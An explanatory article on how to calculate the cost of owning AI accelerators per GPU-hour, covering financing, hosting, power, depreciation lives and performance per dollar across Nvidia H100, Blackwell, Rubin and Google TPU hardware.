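# Total cost of ownership per GPU-hour for AI clusters

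## How to calculate what a GPU-hour costs to own

Total cost of ownership (TCO) is everything a buyer spends to acquire and run equipment. Owners of AI clusters, the large groups of graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips that train and run AI models, usually state it as the cost per GPU-hour, meaning one chip available for one hour. It includes the chip, its server, the network, storage, financing, power, data centre space and staff, but not the profit a cloud company adds when it rents out the chip. For Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024, most estimates are around $1.50 per GPU-hour.

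Cloud operators need to know what a GPU-hour costs to own so they can work out the lowest rental price they can accept. Lenders use the figure to judge whether a cluster will earn enough to repay its debt, and AI developers use it to choose between buying and renting. Forecasters multiply it by the GPU-hours in a training run to estimate the run's cost. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) used $1.42 per H100-hour to estimate that training a model of GPT-3's size on 300 billion tokens cost about $162,000 with late-2024 software.

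Both work at SemiAnalysis, the research firm whose estimates the industry cites most. The firm sells its *AI Cloud TCO Model*, an Excel workbook, separately from its newsletter, so the public sees only some of the model's inputs and outputs. Research groups such as Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) publish cost models of whole data centres, and academic papers often include a small cost model in an appendix.

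### Why buyers' costs differ

In *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, Patel and Nishball (2024) group the owners of rental GPUs by size and access to capital. Hyperscalers, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, have the lowest cost of capital because lenders and shareholders accept a lower return from large, diversified companies. The "neocloud giants" (CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda), which do little besides rent out GPUs, pay more for capital. A couple of dozen "emerging neoclouds" usually pay the most. On $250,000 of equipment repaid over five years, a cost of capital of 13% rather than 8% adds about 12 cents to each GPU-hour.

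Purchase prices also differ between buyers. Nvidia charges most customers similar prices for GPUs but not for network equipment, according to *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026). In the paper's comparison of two similar clusters, the neocloud paid 94% more than the hyperscaler for networking, which raised its all-in capital cost by only 10%.

### The formula

The calculation turns a large upfront payment into a yearly charge, adds a year's running costs and divides by the hours available:

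hourly cost = (yearly capital charge + yearly operating cost) / (number of GPUs × 8,760)

yearly capital charge = all-in capital cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly cost of capital and n is the number of years over which the owner recovers the money. The result depends heavily on n. The second line is the annuity formula that banks use for mortgages, which gives the equal yearly payment that repays the whole sum plus a return of r on the unpaid balance. For a $250,000 eight-GPU server, with r at 10% and n at five years, the payment is about $65,900 a year, or $0.94 per GPU-hour. With no return on the money, it would be $50,000 a year, or $0.71 per GPU-hour.

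The formula divides by the 8,760 hours in a year, so it counts every hour the GPU is available, whether busy or idle. Some authors divide by fewer hours. *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (2025) defines TCO per GPU-hour over the hours "delivered to workloads", which includes the cost of idle time in the hourly figure.

The size of the gap is easy to see in *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), a paper on billing for AI models that lists its inputs:

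- an eight-GPU server at $285,000, plus 18% for networking and storage
- repayment over five years at 9.33%
- yearly operations at 3.5% of capital
- hosting at $150 per kilowatt per month for 10.2 kW, with a multiplier of 1.1

Those inputs work out to $1.70 per hour owned, before electricity. The paper's central estimate is $2.40 per hour used, which assumes the GPUs are in use 70% of the time. That estimate ranges from $1.90 at 90% use to $3.40 at 50%. Either denominator is valid, but comparing an estimate per hour owned with one per hour used is misleading and can make identical hardware look twice as expensive.

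### Hardware, networks and software

The server is the largest cost. An H100 server holds eight GPUs along with ordinary processors, memory, disks and network cards. The best public breakdown of the equipment around the server is now dated. In October 2024, Patel and Nishball priced a cluster of 1,024 H100s in 128 servers. Excluding storage, Nvidia's reference design cost about $318,000 per server, and their own cheaper design cost $283,000.

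About $13,600 of that $35,000 saving came from the server itself, whose price fell from $270,000 to $256,400. The cheaper server uses a mid-range Intel processor, has half the main memory, at one terabyte, and omits two BlueField-3 units, which are Nvidia network cards with their own processors. Training barely uses the Intel processor, the main memory or these cards.

Networks and software account for the rest. A cluster's back-end network carries the data that GPUs exchange during training, and it costs far more than the slower front-end network, which connects the servers to storage and the internet. In Nvidia's design, optical links connect the servers to a lower layer of "leaf" switches, and the leaf switches to an upper layer of "spine" switches. Patel and Nishball placed the switch racks side by side so that cheap copper cables could replace the optical links between the two layers.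 This cut the back end's cost by 24.9%.

They then halved the spine switches from 16 to 8, which raised the saving to 31.6%. This leaves the upper layer able to carry only half the traffic that the servers could send it, an arrangement called 2:1 oversubscription. They argued that this was acceptable because one copy of a model on such a cluster never spans more than 256 GPUs, so the heaviest traffic stays in the lower layer. For the front-end and management networks, they recommended generic switches instead of Nvidia's.

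Software is an easily overlooked cost. Nvidia and its partners list a management package at $4,500 per GPU per year, or $0.51 per GPU-hour, which is about a third of the total cost of owning an H100. By comparison, the whole $35,000 redesign is worth about $0.13 per GPU-hour at 10% over five years. Patel and Nishball advised neoclouds to skip the software package.

Storage is an additional cost for both designs. They suggested starting a 1,024-GPU cluster with two petabytes on at least eight storage servers, and noted that most of this cost is the storage vendor's licence.

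### Space, power and staff

Many owners rent space in someone else's data centre and pay a monthly price for each kilowatt of capacity they reserve. The cost of this arrangement, called colocation, per GPU-hour is that price multiplied by the kilowatts reserved per GPU and divided by 730, the number of hours in an average month.

Data centre rent is priced per kilowatt and should be calculated from the power of the whole server. An H100 chip is rated at 700 watts, but Epoch AI multiplies that by 1.82 to include processors, network and storage, which gives 1.27 kW per GPU, or 10.2 kW for eight. The property firm CBRE's *State of the Market* put the average asking rent in the main North American markets at a record $196.25 per kilowatt per month in the second half of 2025, for tenants taking 250 to 500 kW. At that rent, the space costs about $0.34 per GPU-hour.

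CBRE recorded a further 4.3% rise in rents for tenants of that size in the first half of 2026, which brings them to about $205, and its *Midyear Outlook* forecasts more than $215. Large tenants pay less per kilowatt. CBRE's *Colocation Insights* lists $160 to $185 in Northern Virginia for 10 megawatts or more.

Electricity is normally billed separately. The bill depends on the servers' average power draw, not their rated power, and on power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data centre's total power to the power that reaches its computers. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses an average of 7.3 kW and a maximum of 8.5 kW for an eight-GPU H100 server. The average US industrial electricity price in June 2026 was about 9.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. With a PUE of 1.25, the average draw costs about $0.10 per GPU-hour at that price.

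Improving a data centre's energy efficiency has little effect on the cost of a GPU-hour. Epoch AI cites an average power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.14 for specialised AI data centres in 2023, against 1.43 for US data centres in general, and closing that gap would save between two and three cents per GPU-hour. Location also matters little, because even large differences in electricity prices have a small effect. In *The Compute Coalition*'s model of a 100-megawatt data centre (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), doubling the price of electricity removes $441 million from a life-cycle value of roughly $10 billion.

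US landlords increasingly include "take or pay" minimums in their contracts. CBRE reports that these require tenants to pay for at least 60% to 85% of the power they reserve. If an owner reserves 10.2 kW for a server that draws 7.3 kW, the server uses 72% of the reservation, so with an 85% minimum the owner would pay for power the server didn't use.

Staff and repairs are the least documented input. *Who Pays for Thinking?* assumes they cost 3.5% of capital, or about 17 cents per GPU-hour.

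### A worked example, and later H100 figures

The simplest complete public example is *GPU Cloud Economics Explained* (Patel and Nishball, December 2023). It gives an eight-GPU H100 server a capital cost of $7,025 a month and hosting costs of $1,871 a month, for a total of $8,896. Dividing that by eight GPUs and 730 hours gives $1.52 per GPU-hour. The published figure, which assumes a mediocre operator borrowing at 13%, is $1.525.

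At 13% a year, monthly payments of $7,025 repay about $309,000 over five years or $262,000 over four. Both amounts are plausible for an H100 server and its share of the network at that time, so the monthly payment alone is not enough to determine the repayment period. Patel and Nishball warned that the table was simplified and that many of its assumptions did not match the colocation market even then.

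The example is still useful for its comparison with an ordinary server without GPUs, which cost $301 a month in capital and $220 in hosting.

| Monthly cost | Ordinary server | Eight-GPU H100 server |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $301 | $7,025 |
| Hosting | $220 | $1,871 |
| Hosting as a share of the total | 42% | 21% |

Halving hosting costs makes the ordinary server 21% cheaper to own and the GPU server about 11% cheaper. Hyperscalers built their advantage on running data centres well, and that advantage shrinks when most of the money goes to Nvidia. Patel and Nishball thought this was why so many new companies could enter the business, since they mainly needed capital.

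By August 2025 the price of an H100 server had fallen to about $190,000, and Patel and Nishball put the all-in capital cost for a typical hyperscaler at $250,000. The same article uses the $1.42 per GPU-hour, but its text does not tie that figure to a type of buyer, a cost of capital or a number of years. With the inputs above, $0.94 of capital at 10% over five years, $0.34 of space and $0.10 of electricity add up to about $1.39 before staff and repairs. Four years at 10%, with the hosting cost from 2023, gives $1.45. Because different assumptions produce similar totals, $1.42 is a reasonable number for an H100 but does not imply a particular lifetime or interest rate.

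### Prices in 2026

Buyers in 2026 mostly face newer hardware and higher memory prices. Nishball and colleagues reported in May that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor, at 63% of the component cost of AI chips.

*How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (Data Gravity, 2026), an investor's analysis of actual purchase orders, gives the most concrete hardware price. Small buyers paid just under $5.0 million for a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs, and about $5.68 million with delivery and installation. The installed price is $79,000 per GPU, excluding storage and the cluster's core switches. Nishball and colleagues put the capital cost of the same system at $37.40 per watt. If that refers to the rack's power draw of 132 to 140 kW, the total is $4.9 to $5.2 million, so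 the two sources roughly agree.

### Independent estimates

Epoch AI models a one-gigawatt data centre that a US hyperscaler owns outright. It uses the annuity method described above, which it calls the "capital recovery factor". Each dollar spent on servers and networking costs 24 cents a year, while each dollar spent on buildings costs 13 cents because buildings last longer. Electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, with a PUE of 1.14 and average use at 71% of capacity. The upfront cost is $38 billion and the yearly operating cost is $0.9 billion. Including the annualised upfront cost, the total is $8.5 million a year per megawatt, of which servers make up 60%. Epoch's method is independent of SemiAnalysis, but its server and network prices come from SemiAnalysis' public figures.

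An older version can be used to check the H100 figure. It started from the model in GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, which covered 100 megawatts of H100 servers. Epoch AI puts the cost in that model at $10.8 million per megawatt a year. If 10.2 kW servers fill the whole capacity, that is about $1.57 per GPU-hour, and somewhat more if switches and storage take part of the power. The $1.57 includes land, buildings and taxes, and is about 10% above SemiAnalysis' $1.42, which is close given how many inputs differ.

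| Estimate | Hardware | Cost per hour owned | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Nishball, 2023 | H100 | $1.525 | Simplified; 13% debt |
| Patel and Nishball, 2025 | H100 | $1.42 | Financing terms not stated |
| GovAI model, converted | H100 | about $1.57 | Assumes servers use all the capacity |
| *Who Pays for Thinking?*, converted | Eight-GPU server | about $1.70 | Leaves out electricity |
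| Data Gravity, converted | GB300 | about $2.31 | Leaves out financing |

### Common errors

The largest error in otherwise careful estimates is leaving out the cost of capital. Data Gravity spreads the $5.68 million evenly over five years and adds $318,000 a year for colocation, which gives the $2.31 in the table. Including a 10% return on the money raises it to $2.88. The colocation figure also looks too low. It equals the 2025 market rent on 135 kW, which normally excludes electricity. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would add roughly 23 cents per GPU-hour. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), a paper on the economics of running AI models, also omits the cost of capital. Its figure of $0.78 per hour includes only depreciation, power and maintenance.

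A second mistake is to count only the cost of the GPUs and leave out the rest of the installed rack. In Data Gravity's breakdown, the 72 GPU modules in a GB300 rack cost about $3.4 million, or 60% of the installed rack's cost.

Academic papers often treat rated power as if it were average power. For example, *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (2026) multiplies the equipment's rated power by the electricity price and PUE. For an H100 server, using the rated 10.2 kW instead of the average 7.3 kW overstates the electricity bill by 40%, but this adds only four cents per GPU-hour. The mistake matters more to people planning a data center. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes engineers who count components at less than their rated power when they allocate a site's capacity, and GPUs typically take more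 than 70% of a rack's power.

The hardest error to spot is a rental price labeled as TCO. For a company that rents its GPUs, "total cost" reasonably means the rent plus everything else it spends to get work done, and *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) defines it that way. In the default example of SemiAnalysis' *Cluster TCO Calculator*, a free tool built on that paper's method, rent makes up 98% of the monthly total for the best-rated provider. That total works out to $1.88 per GPU-hour, which looks like an ownership cost but includes the cloud company's margin. Nebius, a neocloud, commissioned a comparison of this kind and advertises that it had the lowest TCO.

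## How many years to spread the hardware cost over

An owner knows what a GPU cost but has to guess how long it will be worth running. For an H100 with an all-in capital cost of $31,250 (one-eighth of the $250,000 server), planning on three years instead of six adds about 61 cents to each GPU-hour, more than space and electricity combined. Published figures range from two to eight years, partly because people use "life" to mean four different periods.

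### Four meanings of a GPU's life

Physical life is how long the hardware keeps working. Economic life is how long it is worth running, which is usually shorter because newer chips do the same work for less. Book life, which accountants call useful life, is the number of years over which a company spreads the cost in its accounts. A fourth period is the term of the loan used to buy the hardware, or of the contract with the customer who rents it.

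| Period | Usual length | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Physical life | Seven years or more | Upper limit for a cost estimate |
| Economic life | Disputed | Cost estimates |
| Book life | Four to six years | Company accounts |
| Loan term | Three to five years | Cash-flow forecasts |

A cost estimate needs the GPU's economic life, which is the time it has to earn back its price. Company accounts use "useful life" instead. *Depreciation of GPUs* (Usvyatsky, 2025) quotes PwC's guide to US accounting standards, under which useful life depends on how a particular company intends to use its equipment. It can differ from both the economic and the physical life, so two companies can correctly report different lives for the same server. Anyone who uses one of those figures in a cost model is also assuming that company's plans for its equipment.

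The loan term mainly affects cash flow. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, puts the repayment period of GPU-backed loans at three to five years, within the term of the customer's contract. An owner who borrows the full $31,250 at 10% for four years pays the lender $1.13 per GPU-hour. If the GPU runs for six years, its capital cost is $0.82 per GPU-hour, but the owner has to make the higher loan payments for the first four years before benefiting from the longer life.

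### How the choice changes the hourly cost

Resale value lowers the capital charge. If C is the all-in capital cost and S is what the owner expects to sell the GPU for after n years, the annuity formula becomes:

yearly capital charge = (C − S / (1 + r)^n) × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

The table applies it to the $31,250 H100, in dollars per GPU-hour.

| Years | No cost of capital | 10% cost of capital | Assumed resale value | 10%, after resale |
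|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.19 | $1.43 | 40% of cost | $1.00 |
| 4 | $0.89 | $1.13 | 30% | $0.89 |
| 5 | $0.71 | $0.94 | 20% | $0.82 |
| 6 | $0.59 | $0.82 | 10% | $0.77 |

Only the 40% figure has any support in market prices; the other percentages are illustrations. National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) cites press reports that H100 systems sell for less than half the price of new ones by their third year.

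With these resale values, the cost gap between three and six years shrinks from 61 cents to 23 cents. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, makes the same point about company accounts. A company that plans to sell its servers after three years should deduct the expected sale price before spreading the cost, so its yearly charge may not be much higher than that of a company that keeps them for six.

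Resale income is hard to count on, though. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, warns that the market for used AI chips is thin and that prices swing with shortages and gluts. Some owners also can't sell freely. According to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *The Second Contract*, the credit agreements of the GPU clouds CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale forbid ordinary sales of GPU servers. A GPU cloud with a loan like that should leave resale out of its estimate, at least until it has repaid the debt.

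The table also spreads the cost evenly over each period, although a GPU loses value fastest at the start. Zeoli favours a textbook method called sum-of-years-digits, which charges 6/21 of the cost in the first of six years, 5/21 in the second and so on down to 1/21. For the $31,250 H100, that comes to $1.02 per GPU-hour in the first year and $0.17 in the sixth, compared with a flat $0.59 (all before any cost of capital). A flat charge is fine for comparing two purchases, but it understates what a new GPU costs in its first year.

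### What companies assume

Between 2020 and 2024, the largest cloud companies lengthened the period over which they depreciate their servers from three or four years to five or six. The table uses the latest annual reports of Amazon (2026) and Microsoft (2026), along with data compiled from other filings in *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) and *Amazon's AI Reality Check* (Clapham, 2025). The figures for Nebius and Lambda, and some of the older history, come from theCUBE Research's *Resetting GPU Depreciation*.

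| Company | Changes to server life | Latest book life |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3 to 4 years in 2020, 5 in 2022, 6 in 2024; some servers back to 5 in 2025 | 5 to 6 years |
| Microsoft | 4 to 6 years in July 2022 | 2 to 6 years |
| Alphabet | 4 to 6 years in 2023 | Generally 6 years |
| Meta | 4 to 5 years by 2024; most servers to 5.5 in 2025 | 5 to 5.5 years |
| Oracle | 4 to 5 years in fiscal 2023, 6 in fiscal 2025 | 6 years |
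| CoreWeave | 5 to 6 years in 2023 | 6 years |
| Lambda | None listed | 5 years |
| Nebius | None listed | 4 years |

Changing the assumed life of the hardware by one year can shift a large company's annual depreciation by billions of dollars. Amazon's extension to six years reduced its 2024 depreciation by $3.2 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, which quotes Amazon's filings. The partial return to five years added $1.4 billion in 2025. Amazon attributed the shorter life to the "increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI. Its decision to retire some equipment early also led to a charge of about $920 million at the end of 2024.

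Amazon's cut in useful life from six years to five probably applies to a minority of its servers and networking gear. The cut raises the yearly depreciation charge by one-thirtieth of an asset's original cost, so the $1.4 billion increase corresponds to roughly $42 billion of equipment. Amazon owned $172 billion of such equipment, at original cost, by the end of 2025.

Meta (2025) lengthened the assumed useful life of its hardware to 5.5 years in the same month that Amazon shortened its own. Meta forecast that the change would reduce that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. The actual reduction was $2.92 billion, which added $2.59 billion to net income.

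On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft announced that it was extending the useful life of its data centres and offices from 15 to 25 years, which it expected to have little effect on the coming year's operating income. It kept the range for servers at two to six years. Amazon likewise kept to five to six years for chips, servers and networking gear, according to its 2026 letter to shareholders.

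These policies are weak evidence about GPUs in particular. Sean points out that none of the large buyers' filings lists GPUs separately. Usvyatsky adds that most of the extensions date from when the companies' data centres held mainly ordinary servers, and that the companies applied the same useful lives to the GPUs that arrived later. The neoclouds own mostly GPUs, so their policies are more relevant, but these range from four years at Nebius to six at CoreWeave.

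### The dispute over six years

In November 2025, Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the US housing market, publicly argued that Nvidia hardware has a real economic life of two to three years. He called the longer lives that companies use in their accounts one of the "common frauds" of the era, and estimated that the big cloud companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

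Nvidia replied in a memo to Wall Street analysts that its customers spread the hardware's cost over four to six years because that is how long they have seen it last and stay in use. SemiAnalysis puts the hardware's economic life at four to five years and rejected a pitch that assumed eight.

Burry's accusation of fraud is the weakest part of his case. Under US rules, a company that changes an estimated life applies the new figure to future years and does not restate old ones. Usvyatsky says an estimate counts as an error only if it was unreasonable given what the company knew at the time, or if the company broke the accounting rules. Cooper adds that a company whose estimated lives are too long eventually records losses on equipment it retires early, as may have happened at Amazon. Burry could still be right that six years is too long, and Usvyatsky expects companies that use six years for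 GPUs to shorten their estimates, as Amazon did.

The debate continued in November 2026, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal answers that old chips can keep working even while companies spread their cost over too many years, and that neither fact shows whether the investment earns enough.

### Failure rates and older chips still in use

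GPUs don't appear to wear out in three years. The usual figure cited for high failure rates comes from Meta's paper on training Llama 3. During 54 days on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs caused 148 unplanned stoppages and their memory caused another 72, or about nine a year per 100 GPUs. Zeoli objects that Meta counted interruptions, and that a restart fixes most memory errors.

Replacements are much rarer. The US research centre NCSA replaced GPUs in its Delta supercomputer at annual rates of 0.36% for A100s (the H100's predecessor) and 0.82% for H100s. The H100 rate is based on only two replacements in 146 days, so the true rate could be several times higher. Replacing 0.82% of GPUs a year at full cost would add about three cents per GPU-hour.

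Cloud companies have kept older models in service for longer than any of the book lives in the table:

- Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch by Zeoli's count.
- Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight years.
- Both companies dropped the K80 after about seven.
- CoreWeave signed a contract in August 2026 that keeps A100s, which date from 2020, in use until 2029.

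These ages count from each model's launch. Cloud providers keep buying a model for several years after that, so many chips were younger when they were retired.

Older chips stay in use partly because they move to easier work. theCUBE Research describes GPUs training models for their first two years, serving users' requests for the next two, and then running batch jobs that can wait. It still expects hyperscalers to settle on a five-year book life because new designs arrive every 12 to 18 months.

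### When to retire a GPU

An owner deciding whether to switch off a GPU should ignore the purchase price, because switching it off doesn't bring the money back. The GPU is worth running as long as its rent exceeds the costs the owner would avoid by turning it off. Zeoli puts the running cost of an A100 at $0.36 an hour for colocation and $0.05 for power. A six-year-old A100 rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, well above the $0.41 total. An owner who has already committed to the space can avoid only the power cost until the lease ends.

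Chris Brightman, chief executive of the investment firm Research Affiliates, applies a stricter test. He treats hardware as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers depreciation, operating cost and cost of capital together, according to *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) in Fortune. In his figures, an H100 made a profit of $36,000 in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth, which is the basis for estimating an economic life of about three years.

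A GPU can fail Brightman's test and still be worth running. Brightman reports returns of 137% in the second year and minus 34% in the fourth, which imply that the GPU was worth about $26,000 and then $13,000. Those values fit a $40,000 GPU written down evenly over six years, or about $6,700 a year. If Brightman calculated returns this way, a GPU that lost $4,400 in the fourth year still brought in at least $2,200 more than it cost to run that year.

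Brightman's test suits a buyer, who hasn't yet spent the money, but the buyer should apply it to the whole period, not to each year separately. Zeoli follows an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000 and rented out 70% of the time at market prices. After running costs, it brings in $32,500 in the first year and $17,800 in the second. That is enough to repay the purchase with a 10% return, so the purchase was a good one whatever happens in year four.

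On 2026 rents, it also passes Brightman's test in year four. Zeoli assumes $2.35 an hour from then on, which leaves about $12,000 a year after running costs, more than the roughly $9,200 a year needed to recover $40,000 over six years at 10%. In using a three-year life, Brightman therefore seems to assume lower rents than owners were getting in 2026. Those rents may not last, and buyers in 2023 benefited from a severe shortage, so later buyers can't assume the same results.

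Taken alone, the running-cost test overestimates a GPU's useful life. A100 rental prices have fallen by about 18% a year. At that rate, they would take another five to seven years to fall to running costs, and the A100 would by then be at least eleven years old. Cloud providers retired earlier GPU models before they reached that age.

One reason to retire a GPU earlier is that it takes up power a newer one could use. An owner who can't get more electricity should replace an old GPU once it earns less per kilowatt, after running costs, than a new one would earn after running costs and its own capital charge. Resale value brings that date forward. Brightman also relies on this power limit, since each generation does much more work per watt and the hyperscalers are short of power. An owner with spare power and no better use for the space can keep the old GPU running for years longer.

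## Comparing chips by work done per dollar of ownership cost

A newer chip usually costs more per hour than an older one but also does more work. Buyers therefore compare chips by performance per TCO dollar, the useful work a chip does divided by what it costs to own. A chip that costs k times as much per hour is the better purchase only if it does more than k times the work. Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts* applies the same rule, dividing relative platform cost by relative token output.

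For inference, which means running a finished model for users, the unit of work is the token, a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost / (tokens per second × 3,600) × 1,000,000

For training, the usual unit is a calculation the chip actually completes:

cost per effective petaFLOP-hour = hourly cost / (peak petaFLOP/s × MFU)

One petaFLOP/s is a quadrillion calculations per second. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of a chip's advertised peak rate that a model's training achieves. The token formula also applies to training. If an H100 costs $1.42 an hour and trains on 728 tokens per second, training costs 54 cents per million tokens.

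### Hopper against Blackwell

In August 2025, Patel and Nishball priced a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, at $3.1 million for a typical hyperscaler, or $3.9 million all-in. The all-in price is about $54,000 per GPU, 1.7 times the H100's $31,250. Operating costs rise by less, even though a GB200 chip draws 1,200 watts and an H100 draws 700. The GB200's total cost of ownership is about 1.6 times the H100's, so it has to be at least 1.6 times as fast to be worth buying instead.

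Better software can close much of a gap that size. Patel and Nishball tracked the training of a GPT-3-sized model on 128 H100s during 2024. With 16-bit numbers, MFU rose from 34% in January to 54% in December, so the same hardware did 57% more work. They credit Nvidia's engineers, who wrote faster routines for matrix arithmetic and for communication between GPUs. Comparisons of a new chip with year-old H100 results may therefore reflect software progress more than hardware differences.

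With 8-bit numbers, MFU rose from 29.5% to 39.5%, and the cost per million tokens fell from 72 cents to 54 cents. With 16-bit numbers, Patel and Nishball measured an MFU of about 54% when training Llama 3 405B on up to 2,304 H100s. The 39.5% represents more work than the 54%, because an H100's peak rate is twice as high with 8-bit numbers. Benchmarks can also overstate a chip's performance. Meta reported an MFU of 41% in its own Llama 3 405B run on 16,000 H100s, compared with the 54% in Patel and Nishball's test.

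Reliability was a bigger problem for the GB200 in 2025. The copper backplane that connects the rack's 72 GPUs remained unreliable even after long burn-in tests, and operators complained that the tools for finding faults were poor. By August, nobody had completed a large training run on GB200s, and the leading labs still used H100s, H200s and TPUs. A stopped rack costs almost as much as a running one, so a rack with more downtime must run faster when it is up to break even. Patel and Nishball expected large improvements by the end of the year.

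By 2026, Blackwell had a clear lead in inference on large models. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* uses results from InferenceX, the firm's public benchmark, for a model with 671 billion parameters. It compares the chips at equal speeds per user, because a GPU that serves more people at once produces more tokens in total but serves each person more slowly.

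| Tokens per second per user | GB200, per million tokens | H100, per million tokens | GB200's advantage per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | $0.082 | $0.59 | 7 times |
| 77 | $0.091 | $1.45 | 16 times |
| 100 | $0.11 | $2.18 | 20 times |

The hourly costs behind the table are $1.86 and $1.17, so the ratio is still 1.6. At the slowest speed, each GB200 does about 11 times the work of an H100, probably because the model is too large for one H100 server. At 8 bits per parameter, the model needs about 671 GB of memory, and an eight-GPU H100 server has 640 GB. It therefore has to run across several servers with slower links between them, while a GB200 rack holds it within one fast network. The gap would probably be much smaller for a model that fits in one H100 server.

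The $1.17 is for a hyperscaler buying in large volumes, which may be why it is lower than the 2025 figure of $1.42. Both costs in a comparison should come from the same source and date. Comparing the GB200's $1.86 with the older $1.42 instead of $1.17 would lower the break-even from 1.6 to 1.3.

### Vera Rubin against Blackwell

The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack follows the GB300 (Blackwell Ultra). Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, estimated that it costs $3.57 per GPU-hour to own, compared with $2.36 for a GB300 and $1.84 for a GB200. To match them on work per dollar, each Rubin GPU therefore has to do 1.5 times the work of a GB300 GPU and 1.9 times that of a GB200 GPU.

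The headline result, from July 2026, is that Rubin delivers five times GB200's performance per dollar on DeepSeek R1. CoreWeave measured this on an engineering-sample rack, and SemiAnalysis had not verified the measurements.

The detailed results are less dramatic. With July 2026 software on the GB200, Rubin's advantage per dollar was about 1.5 times at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and 3 times at 200 to 250. It reached five times in two cases:

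- at 200 tokens per second, against a GB200 running 2025 software
- at 300 tokens per second, against a GB300 that could barely run that fast (a GB200 can't reach that speed at all)

For a buyer choosing between Rubin and a GB200 with current software, 1.5 to 3 times is the better estimate. A buyer who needs very fast responses may have to choose Rubin, since only Rubin could serve 350 tokens per second, at a cost of $4.18 per million output tokens.

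Later results favour Rubin more strongly for AI agents, whose work involves long sessions and many repeated requests. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced an open-source benchmark for this work, based on coding agents. In an announcement co-written with Nvidia, vLLM (2026), an open-source project for running AI models, reported that Rubin achieved 7.8 times GB200's throughput per GPU on that benchmark at equal speed per user. Dividing by the cost ratio of 1.9 gives about four times the work per dollar.

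Nvidia's marketing article *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) advertises a much larger advantage for Rubin, with token costs 35 times lower than GB300's on agentic work. To achieve that at SemiAnalysis' hourly costs, each Rubin GPU would need to produce about 53 times as many tokens per hour as a GB300 GPU. Like the fivefold result above, a ratio that large probably comes from comparing the chips at a speed that GB300 can barely reach.

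The gain in training is smaller. Nvidia (2026) reported up to twice Blackwell Ultra's performance in November's round of MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy. At 1.5 times the hourly cost, that works out to at most about 1.3 times as much training per dollar.

### Google's TPUs: the training estimate

Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), which it rents out and now also sells. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) estimated in *TPUv7* that Ironwood, the seventh generation, costs Google about 44% less per hour than a GB200, while its peak calculation rate and memory bandwidth are only about 10% lower. Google buys the chips through Broadcom, which earns a high margin on them, but Nvidia earns far more on a whole system.

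Outside customers pay more than Google does. Anthropic agreed to take a million Ironwood TPUs, and Patel and colleagues estimated that it would buy 400,000 for about $10 billion and rent the other 600,000 for about $42 billion. They put the rent at $1.60 per TPU-hour, about 41% below the hourly cost of a GB300. At that price, $42 billion covers almost exactly five years of rent for the 600,000 chips.

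Their case for TPUs in training depends on MFU as well as price. They assumed that a GB300 achieves 30% and calculated that Anthropic would break even on TPUs at 19%. The published inputs are enough to reproduce that result. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* gives Ironwood's peak as 4.6 petaFLOP/s, and Briefly's *TPU v7, Google's answer to Nvidia's Blackwell is nearly here* gives the GB300's as 5 petaFLOP/s, both with 8-bit numbers.

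- GB300 hourly cost: $1.60 / (1 − 0.41) = $2.71
- GB300 cost per effective petaFLOP-hour: $2.71 / (5 × 0.30) = $1.81
- Ironwood's break-even MFU: $1.60 / (4.6 × $1.81) = 19%

Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic would pay 52% less for the same training work with Ironwood than with GB300s. This saving depends on Ironwood reaching an MFU of 40%, which they assumed rather than measured.

| Ironwood's MFU | Cost per effective petaFLOP-hour | Saving against a GB300 at 30% |
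|---|---|---|
| 19% | $1.81 | None |
| 30% | $1.16 | 36% |
| 40% | $0.87 | 52% |

There were reasons to expect a higher MFU from TPUs. Nvidia advertises peak rates that its chips can't sustain within their power limits. Even in tests designed to maximise speed, Hopper reached about 80% of its peak and Blackwell between 70% and 80%. Google had less reason to exaggerate, because it built TPUs mainly for itself. Anthropic also employs former Google compiler engineers who know the hardware well.

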